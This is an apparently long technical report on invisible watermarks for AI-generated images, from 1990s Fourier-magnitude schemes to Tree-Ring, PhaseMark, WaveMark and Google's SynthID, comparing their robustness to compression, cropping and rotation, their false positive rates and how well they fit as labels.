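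| Shift | 5, 10 and 15% of the image size | Practically unaffected | Worse, as in the other cropping tests |

Replacing the marked border with plain grey weakened the mark before the rotation or scaling, so each of a test's two versions has to be compared with its own starting point.

At a false positive rate of one in 1,000, a platform that checked a million unmarked images would wrongly label about 1,000 of them. At stricter settings, the detector misses more rotated or enlarged marked images.

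In a separate test, Lin and colleagues compressed the marked images with JPEG at qualities of 90, 80 and 70. Their paper gives the number of images as 2,000, while the patent by Bloom, Cox and colleagues, *Rotation, scale, and translation resilient public watermarking for images*, gives 1,909. Detection was very reliable at relatively high false positive rates and declined with stronger compression. At a stricter false positive rate, the paper still reports about 88% detection for compression in this range, which is fairly good for a mark designed mainly to survive geometric changes.

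The tests don't show that the mark would survive an upload to Facebook, even though Facebook's JPEG qualities also run from 70 to 90. Lin and colleagues reduced images by at most 20% and tested scaling and compression separately, whereas the standard suggested by the platform test is to halve the width and then compress at quality 70. The experiments were done no later than 2000 and used stock photographs, so they support the principle but aren't a benchmark for current watermarks.

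### No identifier, no location and little tolerance of cropping

The detector tests only whether a particular watermark is present. This could be enough for a "made by AI" label if all companies shared one watermark, but identifying the generator would require a different watermark for each company. With one for each of the 95 signatories to the marking part of the EU's Code of Practice, the detector would make 8,550 comparisons per image, and the false positive rate could rise up to 95-fold at the same threshold. A 64-bit identifier would be impractical because the detector can't try 2⁶⁴ patterns one by one.

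Lin and colleagues say that detectors for several bits are possible in principle, and O'Ruanaidh and Pun's watermark carries a 104-bit message. The lack of an identifier is therefore a limitation of Lin and colleagues' design, not of Fourier magnitudes.

The mark can't be used to locate an edit either, because each of the 90 values combines waves that cover the entire image. If the edit is small, the detector still reports the mark.

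Vulnerability to cropping is the watermark's most serious weakness as a label. Cropping removes part of the marked picture, and the sharp new borders spread each wave's energy over neighbouring frequencies. This acts like added noise for the detector. Lin and colleagues' design includes no countermeasure, but they suggest dividing the image into tiles, marking each one and averaging the results in future work.

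The method also assumes that width and height change by the same factor. If someone stretches an image in only one direction, its log-polar map changes shape instead of just shifting. O'Ruanaidh and Pun's scheme has the same limitation. The Code of Practice requires marks to withstand ordinary changes, including a new aspect ratio, so neither scheme would meet this requirement by itself.

### Undoing the distortion with a registration pattern

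An embedder can add a second hidden signal that shows how the image has changed, instead of making the message itself invariant. O'Ruanaidh and Pereira (1998) took this approach in *A secure robust digital image watermark* after concluding that the fully invariant scheme was more interesting in theory than in practice. Their embedder hides the message in mid-frequency Fourier magnitudes and adds a registration pattern, a set of points whose positions depend on a key.

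The detector converts the Fourier magnitudes of the received image to log-polar coordinates and slides the known pattern over them until it matches. The distances it slides the pattern along the two axes give the rotation and the scale. The detector can then read the message from the corrected positions. If someone has changed the aspect ratio but not rotated the image, the detector can use log u and log v as coordinates instead, which turns the changes in width and height into two separate shifts.

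O'Ruanaidh and Pereira argue that the pattern should be more robust than the message because it has to convey less information. The angle and the scale each take about 10 bits to specify to one part in a thousand, while the message has about 100 bits. They also cite Fleet and Heeger, who had earlier hidden eight dots in an image's magnitudes and used them to recover its orientation and scale after printing and scanning.

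O'Ruanaidh and Pereira's own tests mainly concern compression and contrast. Their watermark reader recovered the whole message from a strongly marked picture after JPEG compression at quality 15 had reduced the file to less than 1% of its original size. They do not report how accurately the pattern corrects rotation or scaling.

Lin and colleagues object to registration patterns because a second signal alters the image further and because, if all images share the same pattern, an attacker can compare many of them to find and remove it. O'Ruanaidh and Pereira make the positions depend on a key, but they concede that anyone with the key can disable the mark. This is a problem for a label that the public must be able to check. A company could keep the key on its own server and check images that people upload, but it couldn't safely give them a detector to run themselves.

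Another option is to repeat the watermark across the image. Comparing the image with shifted copies of itself then reveals a grid of matches, whose spacing and angle show any scaling or rotation. As with a registration pattern, the detector has to identify the distortion correctly before it can read the message, and either step can fail.

### Why small blocks lose the invariance

A tamper-detection scheme that transforms each block separately can't rely on these properties, even if it uses Fourier magnitudes. The following row of eight pixels shows why:

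130, 140, 100, 100, 60, 80, 90, 70.

Shifting it one place to the right, with the last pixel moving to the front, gives

70, 130, 140, 100, 100, 60, 80, 90.

The table shows the magnitude of the slowest wave when a program transforms the whole row and when it first cuts the row into two blocks of four.

| | Whole row | First block | Second block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shift | 117.2 | 50.0 | 31.6 |
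| After the shift | 117.2 | 76.2 | 36.1 |

The whole row still contains the same pixels in the same circular order, but the first block has lost a pixel of value 100 and gained one of value 70, so it isn't a shifted version of the old block. If the 100 had moved to the front of its own block, the magnitude would have stayed at 50.

The damage depends on how much of the content changes. Trimming one column from an image replaces half the pixels in each 2 × 2 block of the reader's grid and an eighth of those in each 8 × 8 block. In an image 1,024 pixels wide, the same cut removes about 0.1% of the pixels. A large crop still harms a whole-image mark because it removes much more of the picture.

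Rotation is an even bigger problem for small blocks. Apart from the average, a 2 × 2 block has only a horizontal, a vertical and a diagonal wave. Turning the image by 30 degrees should turn the horizontal wave by 30 degrees, but the block has no coefficient for that direction. The block grid also stays upright when the image turns, so the blocks no longer line up with the same parts of the image.

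A whole-image Fourier watermark survives rotation and scaling only if the watermark's reader allows for how these changes move the magnitudes. Hamidi, El Haziti and colleagues (2019), in *A blind Robust Image Watermarking Approach exploiting the DFT Magnitude*, compute the DFT of the whole image, divide its magnitudes into 8 × 8 blocks and hide bits in a DCT of each block. Their reader looks for the bits at fixed positions, and they leave resistance to rotation and scaling to future work.

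They report almost perfect extraction of a 988-bit logo after JPEG compression at qualities from 60 to 75. This is surprising because their PSNR of more than 61 decibels corresponds to a typical change of less than 0.23 grey levels, which is smaller than the error normally caused by rounding to whole pixel values.

Blocks can still tolerate shifts, but only if they all carry the same watermark, as O'Ruanaidh and Pereira propose for very large images. If someone crops the image, the part of the watermark that leaves a block on one side is replaced by an identical part from its neighbour. This shifts the watermark circularly within each block and leaves its magnitudes unchanged, although the picture underneath still interferes with the reading. The watermark's waves must also have matching phases in all blocks, or the parts from neighbouring blocks may cancel each other out. Authentication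 bits in schemes such as Ghoshal and Mandal's or SARI differ from block to block, so after a crop each block of the reader's grid contains a mixture of different bits.

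## Fourier patterns in the starting noise of image generators

Many image generators turn random noise into a picture, so a provider can put a watermark in the noise before generation begins. In *Tree-Ring Watermarks*, Wen, Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2023) embed a Fourier pattern in this noise and leave the rest of the process unchanged. Their detector runs the generator approximately backwards from an image to recover the noise, then tests it for the pattern.

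### How a diffusion model makes an image

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. During training, a program mixes each picture x₀ with Gaussian noise ε,

xₜ = √aₜ · x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · ε,

and a neural network learns to predict the noise from the mixture. The number aₜ sets how much of the picture remains. It is close to 1 when t is small and close to 0 at the last step, where almost only noise is left.

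To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise and works back to a picture, often in 50 steps. At each step the network predicts the noise, ε̂. The program uses this prediction to estimate the finished picture, then mixes the estimate with a little less noise than before:

x̂₀ = (xₜ − √(1 − aₜ) · ε̂) / √aₜ

xₜ₋₁ = √aₜ₋₁ · x̂₀ + √(1 − aₜ₋₁) · ε̂

Suppose one value in the mixture is 1.0, aₜ is 0.36 and the network predicts noise of 0.5. The estimate for the picture is (1.0 − 0.8 × 0.5) / 0.6 = 1.0. If a is 0.64 at the next step, the value in the mixture becomes 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.1.

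These formulas describe DDIM (denoising diffusion implicit models), a method that adds no new randomness during generation, so the same noise, prompt and settings always give the same picture. With different noise, the same prompt gives a picture with a different layout.

Stable Diffusion, the family of open models used in most of the tests below, does all this in a latent, which for a 512 × 512 colour image is four channels of 64 × 64 numbers. Each position in the latent covers 8 × 8 pixels. A decoder network turns the finished latent into pixels, and an encoder network turns pixels back into a latent.

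### Recovering the starting noise

DDIM's steps involve no randomness, so a program can retrace them from the picture to the noise. Each backward step needs the network's prediction for the noisier version of the picture, but the program doesn't have that version yet. It uses the prediction for the current version instead and relies on the two predictions being similar.

In the example above, the program starts from 1.1, and the network might predict noise of 0.48 instead of 0.5. The backward step then gives 0.993 instead of 1.0. Errors like this accumulate over the steps, and the encoder adds its own. The detector also doesn't have the prompt, so Wen and colleagues use an empty one. They still detected their mark when the prompt strongly influenced the image.

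### The ring pattern and its test

Wen and colleagues take the Fourier transform of the starting noise, overwrite the coefficients within a circle around the lowest frequency, and transform the result back. With their radius of 10, the circle contains 317 of the 4,096 coefficients in a 64 × 64 channel. They call the values inside the circle the key.

"Tree-Ring Watermarks" compares three kinds of key. A key of zeros looks the same after any rotation, but it is very unlike the Gaussian noise the model was trained on, and every company using it would have the same key. Random values resemble that noise but no longer match once the image is rotated. The third key, which gives the method its name, consists of concentric rings, each with a single value drawn from a Gaussian distribution, so rotation leaves it unchanged.

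The detector compares the recovered coefficients yᵢ with the key kᵢ by computing

η = (1/σ²) · Σ |kᵢ − yᵢ|², summed over the circle,

where σ² is the average of |yᵢ|². Running the generator backwards on an unmarked image should give ordinary Gaussian noise. In that case η follows a known distribution, the noncentral chi-squared, with 317 degrees of freedom and a noncentrality of Σ|kᵢ|²/σ². The detector calculates how likely a value as small as η would be by chance, and reports a mark if this probability is below the chosen false positive rate.

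If the key's values are about as large as typical noise, η averages 634 for unmarked images, with a standard deviation of 44. For a marked image, η would be 0 if the noise were recovered perfectly.

### Why the pattern survives JPEG

*Secure Seed-Based Multi-bit Watermarking for Diffusion Models from First Principles* (Gesny and Giboulot, 2026) measured how much the recovered noise differs from the original for 100 images from each of three newer generators. The original noise has a variance of 1, so the difference between two unrelated noise arrays would have a variance of 2.

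| Generator | No change | JPEG quality 80 | JPEG quality 50 | 50% centre crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sana | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 1.94 |
| Z-Image Turbo | 0.35 | 0.90 | 1.08 | 1.51 |
| Qwen | 0.34 | 0.78 | 1.09 | 2.09 |

If the error is spread evenly over the frequencies, η for a 317-value key is roughly 317 times the figure in the table. JPEG at quality 50 would give about 133 on Sana and 342 on Z-Image. Even the higher value is more than six standard deviations below the 634 expected for an unmarked image. (These models' latents have different shapes from Stable Diffusion's, so the calculation is only illustrative.)

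Watermarks stored in the low-order bits of pixel blocks fail under much milder compression than the noise pattern does, since the pattern doesn't depend on any single bit. According to Wen and colleagues, the pattern appears as minor changes in the layout of the scene, and JPEG preserves layout because viewers would notice its loss. Compression still disturbs each recovered value, but the test combines the evidence from all 317 values.

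Cropping does far more damage. On Sana and Qwen, the noise recovered after a 50% centre crop differs from the original noise about as much as freshly drawn noise does. Gesny and Giboulot conclude that no current system of this kind can resist such a crop.

### Conflicting results for Tree-Ring

Wen and colleagues tested the mark on 1,000 marked and 1,000 unmarked images from Stable Diffusion 2, and repeated this five times. They mainly report the AUC, the chance that a marked image scores higher than an unmarked one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The ring key reached 0.999 after JPEG compression at quality 25, 0.961 after random cropping and rescaling, and 0.935 after a rotation of 75 degrees. The random key fell to 0.486 under the same rotation, as its design suggests.

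A detector with a high AUC can still miss many marked images. Averaged over unaltered images and six kinds of processing, the ring key had an AUC of 0.975 but detected only 69.4% of marked images at a false positive rate of 1%.

Later tests conflict on whether the watermark can still be detected after an image is rotated. *Invisible Watermarks* (2024) describes a reimplementation that matched the original on unaltered images but had an AUC of only 0.463 after rotation. Changing the latent channel, the model version or the sampling method didn't help. *On the Intrinsic Limited Robustness of Latent-Based Watermarking* (Yeh, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports no such vulnerability at a false positive rate of 1%, although even a rotation of 5 degrees moved the recovered pattern further from the key.

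Qian, Cao and colleagues (2026) report in *AnchorMark* that rotating an image rotates its recovered noise by the same angle. This supports the reasoning behind the rings, but the recovery also adds errors, and a less accurate implementation may lose the pattern. Qian and colleagues place an extra pattern in the centre of the noise so that the detector can estimate the angle and undo the rotation, much as registration patterns did for finished images in the 1990s.

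The JPEG results conflict too. Lee and Cho (2025), in *Semantic Watermarking Reinvented*, detected only 54.8% of Tree-Ring marks after compression at quality 25, again at a false positive rate of 1%. The difference in measures can't explain the gap, since an AUC of 0.999 implies at least 85% detection at that rate. Lee and Cho used a radius of 14 and a slightly different version of Stable Diffusion, so the mark seems sensitive to its settings.

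### Keeping the noise real-valued

Part of the weakness comes from a mathematical error in the original design. A diffusion model needs real numbers as its starting noise, and the Fourier coefficients of real numbers come in pairs with equal real parts and opposite imaginary parts, a property called Hermitian symmetry. In the 4 × 4 block from the first section, for example, the coefficients at u = 1 and u = 3 were 30 − 40i and 30 + 40i.

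A ring with the value 3 + 2i all the way round breaks the symmetry rule for real-valued noise, because opposite points should be 3 + 2i and 3 − 2i. The inverse transform then produces complex numbers, and Tree-Ring's embedder drops their imaginary parts. This replaces each coefficient on the ring with the average of 3 + 2i and 3 − 2i, which is 3. The detector still compares the result with 3 + 2i, although the noise never contained the imaginary part of that value.

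Lee and Cho write the correct mirror values into the other half of each ring and call the result HSTR. They also transform only the central 44 × 44 positions of the latent, so that trimming the edges removes less of the mark. Across unaltered images and 11 kinds of processing, the detection rate at a 1% false positive rate was 65.3% for Tree-Ring and 97.1% for HSTR. Ignoring the imaginary parts in the original Tree-Ring detector raised Tree-Ring's rate to 80.5%.

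HSTR's gain can't be attributed to the symmetry alone. Lee and Cho (2026) point out in *Diffusion-Generated Image Watermarking* that HSTR also moved the pattern to the centre, so the comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two changes.

With Tree-Ring, it is also hard to identify which key an image carries. *Hidden in the Noise* (2024) notes that only a few keys are distinguishable. Lee and Cho's detector picked the right key from 2,048 for 30.3% of unaltered Tree-Ring images and 100% of HSTR images.

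Their second design, HSQR, replaces the rings with a small QR code, half in the real parts of the coefficients and half in the imaginary parts. The code can hold up to 72 bits, but in the test the detector only chose the closest match from a list of at most 8,192 known codes. Identifying a code on that list takes at most 13 bits, so the test doesn't show that the detector could read an arbitrary 72-bit message.

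Lee and Cho didn't test whether HSQR's QR code pattern survives rotation. Yeh and colleagues found that HSQR is vulnerable to it, probably because rotation moves the square pattern away from the positions the detector reads.

### PhaseMark: changing the latent after generation

*PhaseMark* (Lee and Cho, 2026) marks the finished image instead of the noise. It encodes the image into a latent, takes the Fourier transform of the central 44 × 44 positions in each channel and selects 2 × 2 groups of neighbouring coefficients at middle frequencies. The 2 × 2 blocks in Ghoshal and Mandal's scheme are groups of pixels instead.

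Each group carries one bit. The strongest variant sets the phase of all four coefficients to 90 degrees for a 1 and −90 degrees for a 0, without changing their magnitudes. The program then restores the mirror symmetry and decodes the latent into pixels. Each of the four channels holds 32 bits, for a total payload of 128 bits.

The detector only has to encode the image and check the phases to read the message. By Lee and Cho's formula, 78 of the 128 bits must match to confirm a given message at a false positive rate of 1%, and 96 must match when searching among a million users at the same overall rate.

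PhaseMark also gives clearer evidence about Fourier symmetry. Lee and Cho tested a related variant with and without the symmetry, keeping everything else the same. The detector identified the right user among a million for 98.0% of images with the symmetry and 69.4% without it.

The strongest variant causes some visible loss of image quality, with a PSNR of 31.7 decibels. A weaker variant reaches 34.2 decibels, but after JPEG compression at quality 25, its detection rate falls to 87% and it identifies the right user in only 43% of images.

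### BiSLW: a learned mark in two frequency bands

*BiSLW* (Pandit, 2026) applies a cosine transform to the latent and uses neural networks to generate the pattern. One small network adds the message to the low frequencies, and another adds the same message to the high ones. Two more networks read the message back, and the detector averages their outputs. The networks are trained on images with simulated compression, blur, noise and cropping.

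A provider can apply BiSLW just before the decoder produces the pixels, which adds about 1 millisecond, or to a finished image, which adds 33 milliseconds. With a 32-bit message, Pandit reports perfect or nearly perfect reading after each kind of processing on its own, including a reduction to 70% of the original size and a rotation of 15 degrees. When he applied all of them in sequence, the networks read 98% of the bits correctly. This sequence comes closest to the standard suggested by the platform test, which is to read the message from an image shrunk to half its width and saved at JPEG quality 70.

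The perfect score for rotation is surprising, because Pandit doesn't list rotation among the distortions used in training. It also depends on a short message, since accuracy falls to 96% for 64 bits and 77% for 96 bits. Accuracy then rises to 82% for 128 bits, which suggests some random variation.

Pandit doesn't give a false positive rate. If the bits read from unmarked images are random, a detector that accepts any image with at least 28 of 32 matching bits would wrongly accept about 1 unmarked image in 100,000. But the share of marked images that would pass that threshold can't be worked out from an average accuracy of 98%.

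### WaveMark: wavelets in the starting noise

*WaveMark* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) also puts the watermark in the starting noise, but uses wavelets instead of waves that cross the whole picture. Each wavelet coefficient describes a small area, so the embedder can spread copies of a bit over different places. WaveMark hides 31 copies of each of 64 bits.

For each copy, the embedder takes the coefficients at one position in all four channels and combines them into one number, with plus and minus signs chosen by a secret key. It sets the size of this number to 0 for one bit value and to √5, or about 2.24, for the other. The detector recovers the noise and checks whether the number's size is above the midpoint of 1.12. It then takes a majority vote among the copies.

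The copies help against cropping. If half the picture is cropped out, about 15 copies of a bit remain. The other 16 become random, so about 8 of them are right by chance, and the correct value wins the majority vote by roughly 23 to 8. A Fourier coefficient has no separate copies, because every part of the transformed area contributes to it.

### Results side by side

The table gives the share of marked images detected or, for BiSLW and WaveMark, the average share of bits read correctly. All the images except BiSLW's are 512 × 512 pixels and come from Stable Diffusion 2.1. The Tree-Ring figures are from Lee and Cho's comparison.

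| Mark | Payload | False positive rate | JPEG | Cropping | Resizing | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-Ring | None | 1% | 54.8% at quality 25 | 50.9% (centre, half the area kept); 73.4% (random, 70% kept) | Not tested | Not tested |
| HSTR | None; 2,048 keys tested | 1% | 99.4% at quality 25 | 100% for both crops | Not tested | Not tested |
| HSQR | Up to 72 bits | 1% | 100% at quality 25 | 100% for both crops | Not tested | Not tested |
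| PhaseMark, strongest variant | 128 bits | 1% | 100% at quality 25 | 100% for both crops | Not tested | Not tested |
| BiSLW | 32 bits | Not stated | 100% of bits at quality 70 | 99–100% of bits, 10% removed | 100% of bits at 0.7× | 100% of bits at 15° |
| WaveMark | 64 bits | 0.03% | 99.94% of bits | 99.75% of bits, 50% random crop | Not tested | Not tested |

The WaveMark figures come from only 100 images per test, and WaveMark's false positive rate applies to a detector that accepts 46 matching bits out of 64.

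The cropping results look inconsistent with Gesny and Giboulot's conclusion that no system based on starting noise resists a 50% crop. The likely explanation is that Cao and colleagues fill the missing area with black, so the rest of the picture keeps its size and position. On a real platform, a cropped image arrives without padding, and a detector that enlarges it to 512 × 512 pixels shifts and stretches everything in it.

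In PhaseMark, a wave at the middle of the frequency band repeats about every 25 pixels. Moving the picture by a quarter of that, about 6 pixels, turns the phase by 90 degrees, and any larger shift starts to flip bits. Perfect detection after the loss of half the area is therefore plausible only if the remaining part stayed in place. HSTR and HSQR also read fixed positions in the latent, so the same probably applies to their results.

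Shrinking an uncropped image should be much less harmful. The detector can enlarge it to the expected size, leaving mainly a loss of fine detail, similar to blur. Tree-Ring's AUC after blurring was 0.999 in Wen and colleagues' test. Still, of these six marks, only BiSLW comes with a test of resizing alone.

### Different marks fail under different operations

In *The Orthogonal Vulnerabilities of Generative AI Watermarks*, Yu and Wei (2026) compared Tree-Ring with RivaGAN, a neural network that hides bits in the pixels of a finished image. They made 2,000 images with each mark using Stable Diffusion 1.5 and applied four operations at 30 strengths. They counted a mark as lost if its score fell below 0.2 while the image's content remained recognisably the same.

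| Operation | RivaGAN marks lost | Tree-Ring marks lost |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 22.0% | 0% |
| Cropping | 22.7% | 43.2% |
| AI redraws the whole image | 67.5% | 17.7% |
| AI fills in part of the image | 66.8% | 10.3% |

Cropping damaged the mark in the noise more than the mark in the pixels, and AI editing did the reverse. An AI editor rebuilds the fine texture that holds RivaGAN's bits but tends to keep the layout, while a crop keeps the texture but changes the layout.

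The exact percentages mean little, because Yu and Wei had to score the two marks in different ways and don't give a false positive rate. The cropping figure is also an average over cuts of 5% to 90% of the area. But the pattern matches Lee and Cho's tests, in which RivaGAN's bits were 99% correct after cropping and only 61% correct after a diffusion model redrew the image.

Yu and Wei suggest combining both kinds of mark, though they expect the two to interfere with each other if combined naively. They also describe both weaknesses as inherent to the two approaches, but they tested only one mark of each kind, which is not enough to support that claim. HSQR uses the same starting noise as Tree-Ring and did far better in the cropping tests above.

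### Access to the generator, cost and false positives

Tree-Ring, HSTR, HSQR and WaveMark all need the generator, or a close substitute, to recover the starting noise. Wen and colleagues see this as an advantage because outsiders can't check whether they have damaged the mark. But it also means that a newspaper can check an image only through a detector that the generator's company runs.

Anyone who runs an open model on their own computer can start from ordinary noise, so images carry the mark only if the user cooperates. Gesny and Giboulot therefore consider marks in the starting noise unsuitable for open models.

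WaveMark assumes that every user has a separate key, which also makes detection harder because somebody who finds an image online doesn't know whose key to try. At WaveMark's false positive rate, a company that tried a million keys on one unmarked image would get about 300 false matches. A single key for the whole company, with the user's number in the message, avoids this search and is enough for a label.

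Recovering the noise is also slow. Lee and Cho measured 4.1 seconds per image, against 0.05 seconds for PhaseMark. At those speeds, one processor would take about 1,140 hours to check a million images by recovering the noise, and about 14 hours with PhaseMark. The gap may shrink, as *FARI* (2026) and *OSI* (2026) propose ways to recover the noise in a single step.

Yeh and colleagues go further and call it "mathematically counterproductive" to keep working on marks in the latent. They derive limits on how much a change to the pixels can grow when the image is converted back to its starting noise, and these limits allow small changes to grow. A detector with a stricter false positive rate tolerates less of this error. They recommend adding marks to finished images instead.

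The argument by Yeh and colleagues does not fully support their conclusion. It puts an upper limit on the amplification of errors but does not establish the usual amount, and HSQR's results under strong JPEG compression show that the errors can stay manageable. Yeh and colleagues also acknowledge that their assumptions about the generator may not always hold in practice.

The usual tests are too lenient. A false positive rate of 1% is far too high for a platform that checks millions of images, and tests with 1,000 unmarked images can't directly measure a rate far below one in 1,000. A designer can calculate a stricter threshold, as was done for Tree-Ring and WaveMark, but only by assuming that unmarked images behave like random noise.

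Deliberate removal of these marks remains possible, as Cao and colleagues' own tests of WaveMark confirm.

Finally, a mark in the starting noise can't be added to a picture that already exists. One method, ZoDiac, works around this by searching for marked noise that reproduces the picture, but it takes more than seven minutes per image. The AI Act's duty to mark also covers photographs that an AI system has substantially altered, so an editing tool that doesn't generate its output from marked noise would need something like PhaseMark or the second version of BiSLW. These can mark any image, but the picture has to pass through the encoder and decoder, which lose some detail even without a watermark. In Lee and Cho's tests, that step alone limited the PSNR to 36.4 decibels.

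## SynthID and other invisible marks in commercial use

Google labels its AI images with SynthID, an invisible watermark that it adds after a generator has finished the picture. One neural network, the encoder, makes small changes to the pixels, and another, the decoder, looks for those changes. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, which Google DeepMind developed. By the time the paper appeared, Google had used it on more than ten billion images and video frames.

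### Why Google marks finished images

Google has many image generators and keeps replacing them. A mark in the starting noise depends on one model, so Google would need a new detector for each model and version, or one detector trained to recognise all their marks. A separate encoder can mark the output of any generator, and the payload can indicate which generator made the image. Engineers can also update the encoder or switch it off without changing the generator.

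Detection also takes less compute. Gowal and colleagues expect social media platforms and search engines to check most of the images people share, so the decoder would run far more often than the encoder. Recovering the starting noise for each check would be slow. The encoder should add less than 10% to the time it takes to generate an image.

The encoder slightly reduces image quality because it alters a finished picture. Some watermarks embedded in the starting noise avoid this loss in theory, though they may make a generator's images less varied.

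### Training the encoder and decoder

Google's engineers don't choose which pixels or frequencies carry the mark. A training program searches for an encoder f and a decoder g that minimise the average of

ℓ(g(τ(f(x))), +1) + ℓ(g(τ(x)), −1), subject to d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε.

Here x is an image and τ is a randomly chosen change, such as compression or cropping. The first term is the penalty for failing to detect the mark in a marked image after the change. The second is the penalty for detecting a mark in an unmarked image after the change. The condition keeps the visible difference d between the original and the marked image below a limit ε.

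A common penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the decoder assigns to the right answer. If the decoder assigns a 99% probability to a marked image being marked, the penalty is 0.01. If JPEG compression then removes a faint, fine-grained pattern and leaves the decoder no better than chance, the probability falls to 50% and the penalty rises to 0.69. The program then adjusts the encoder towards patterns that survive compression, and the decoder towards the traces that remain.

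The networks also learn to hide and read a message. Google treats this as a separate task from detection, so the decoder can detect a mark even if it can't read the whole message.

### Invisibility and false positives

The SynthID team put image quality first because the teams that build image generators want to release their best work. In internal tests, team members see the original and the marked image side by side and try to pick the marked one. The team wants them to succeed between 40% and 60% of the time, which is close to guessing. Outside raters see one image at a time, as users do, and report any flaws.

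Gowal and colleagues collected 10,000 ratings from outside raters for each watermarking method they compared, using 1,000 images from Google's Imagen generator. Calculated measures such as PSNR were a poor substitute for these ratings. Two rival methods, VideoSeal 0.0 and TrustMark-Q, scored well on the calculated measures but did badly with the raters.

Logos, sparse drawings and other pictures with large plain areas are especially hard to mark invisibly. Gowal and colleagues discuss leaving nearly uniform images unmarked, though this would lower the share of synthetic images that carry a mark.

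Many designers set their detection threshold by assuming that the bits read from unmarked images behave like coin tosses. Gowal and colleagues avoid this assumption, since it usually doesn't hold for real decoders. They compare each new image with a collection of images known to be unmarked:

p = (1 + k) / (n + 1),

where n is the number of images in the collection and k is the number whose detection score is at least as high as the new image's. If four out of 9,999 unmarked images score that high, p is 0.05%. A detector that reports a mark only when p is at most 0.1% has a false positive rate of at most 0.1%, provided that the images it checks resemble the collection. For a rate of one in a million, the collection needs at least 999,999 images.

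The same calculation on marked images limits the share of marks the detector misses. The detector can meet both limits by returning no result in unclear cases.

### Test results

The published tests cover SynthID-O, a variant Google offers to partners, not the version it uses on its own images. SynthID-O hides 136 bits in a 512 × 512 pixel image. Gowal and colleagues applied 30 kinds of change to 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, first at random strengths and then at the most severe setting for each. They ran the same tests on seven other neural watermarks. Each method had a single detection threshold, chosen to give an average false positive rate of 0.1% at the most severe settings.

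| Kind of change | SynthID-O, random strength | SynthID-O, most severe | Best other method, most severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 100% | 100% | 99.8% (StegaStamp) |
| Noise | 99.98% | 99.96% | 100% (StegaStamp and WAM) |
| Text or logos on top | 100% | 100% | 100% (three methods) |
| Quality | 99.99% | 99.99% | 100% (StegaStamp) |
| Spatial | 99.98% | 99.97% | 76.0% (WAM) |
| Combinations | 99.96% | 98.06% | 56.0% (WAM) |
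| All 30 changes | 99.98% | 99.72% | 83.4% (WAM) |

The figures are the share of marked images detected. WAM, short for Watermark Anything, comes from researchers at Meta.

JPEG compression presumably belongs under quality and cropping under spatial changes, while resizing could belong under either. The tables don't give separate results for each operation or list the JPEG qualities and crop sizes, so it is unclear whether SynthID-O would meet the standard suggested by the platform test (half the width, then JPEG at quality 70). The combined changes most closely resemble that test.

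Several rival methods also work well after an image loses quality. StegaStamp detected every mark in that category, though the raters found more flaws in its images than in any other method's. The methods differ most when a change moves the picture, which also caused the block-based schemes to fail.

The payload is less durable than the mark. After the most severe combinations, the decoder read 89.5% of the bits correctly, so about 14 of the 136 were wrong. When Gowal and colleagues detected the mark by comparing the decoded message with a known one, the detection rate for these combinations fell from 98% to 92%. The tests didn't include an error-correcting code, which could repair some wrong bits but would shorten the message.

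The robustness tests used real photographs, while the quality tests used generated images with nine times as many pixels, so no test shows that the mark is both invisible and durable in the same images. Google also ran the tests itself. Outside evidence is less favourable. *Beyond Generation* (Salamon, Franqueira and Li, 2026) cites work by Han and colleagues in which even basic alterations weakened SynthID's signal.

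### Whether SynthID is a frequency-domain watermark

Salamon and colleagues also cite Gowal and colleagues for the claim that SynthID puts its signature in the image's "frequency domain". But Gowal and colleagues discuss Fourier, cosine and wavelet transforms only in connection with older or rival methods. They define SynthID's encoder as a function that takes an image and returns an image. Google DeepMind likewise describes the image mark as going "directly into the pixels".

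The confusion may come from SynthID's audio version, which computes a spectrogram showing how strong each frequency is at each moment and adds the mark there.

Gowal and colleagues don't publish the design of their networks, which could use a transform internally. Like every change to pixels, the mark also has a pattern in the frequency domain, and a network trained to withstand JPEG compression may well favour low frequencies. But their paper gives no evidence that the bits sit in a fixed set of coefficients where an outsider could look for them.

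Salamon and colleagues say that SynthID in theory overcomes the trade-off between image quality and signal strength. Gowal and colleagues say the most important trade-off they had to manage was between quality, robustness and payload.

### Training instead of a coefficient rule

To make SARI tolerate JPEG, Lin chose particular coefficients and took their step sizes from a JPEG table. SynthID's engineers instead choose the changes the mark must survive and use training to find a suitable pattern. This allows for more kinds of change, because training can include crops, rotations and compression together.

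JPEG is hard to train against because it rounds values. Training requires calculating how a slight change to the pattern would affect the penalty, but rounding often removes a slight change completely. Designers therefore commonly train with a smoothed approximation of JPEG and have to check the result on real files.

SynthID's main disadvantage is that it has no proof of robustness like the one behind SARI's tolerance of JPEG. Training only improves SynthID's average performance over many images and changes, so the mark may fail in a particular picture, and nobody can predict which one. Gowal and colleagues note that a neural network may be less robust to a small rotation than to one of 90 degrees, and that how well networks generalise from one change to another is poorly understood. They therefore have to test each change they care about, as well as combinations of changes.

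Testing can't fully replace a proof. A detector that found the mark in all 10,000 test images could still have a true failure rate of about 3 in 10,000. SynthID-O's average failure rate at random strengths, 0.02%, would mean 20,000 missed labels in 100 million images. That is a good result for a label. SARI's guarantee doesn't cover resizing or cropping.

Mistakes in the encoder are also hard to correct. Google can improve the decoder at any time, but images already in circulation keep their old marks, with whatever weaknesses those have. The decoder therefore has to recognise every earlier version of the mark.

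### Who can check an image

Google gave early testers access to a SynthID detector in May 2025 and opened it to everyone in October 2026. The detector recognises marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, and Google has promised support for Apple, according to *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI adopted SynthID in May 2026 and now adds it, along with C2PA metadata, to images from ChatGPT, Codex and its API. OpenAI says the watermark is more likely to survive a screenshot, while the metadata can hold more information.

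The detector has become more important for Google's images because Google has let users remove the visible mark since August 2026. Bonk (2026) notes in *Google will now allow users to remove visible watermarks from AI content* that the invisible mark stays.

Google had marked more than 100 billion images and videos by May 2026, according to *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026), and more than 180 billion by October, an increase of roughly 570 million a day. The earlier figure of ten billion isn't directly comparable because it counted video frames. Users of Google Search, Gemini and Chrome make about a million checks a day, so they check very few of the marked items.

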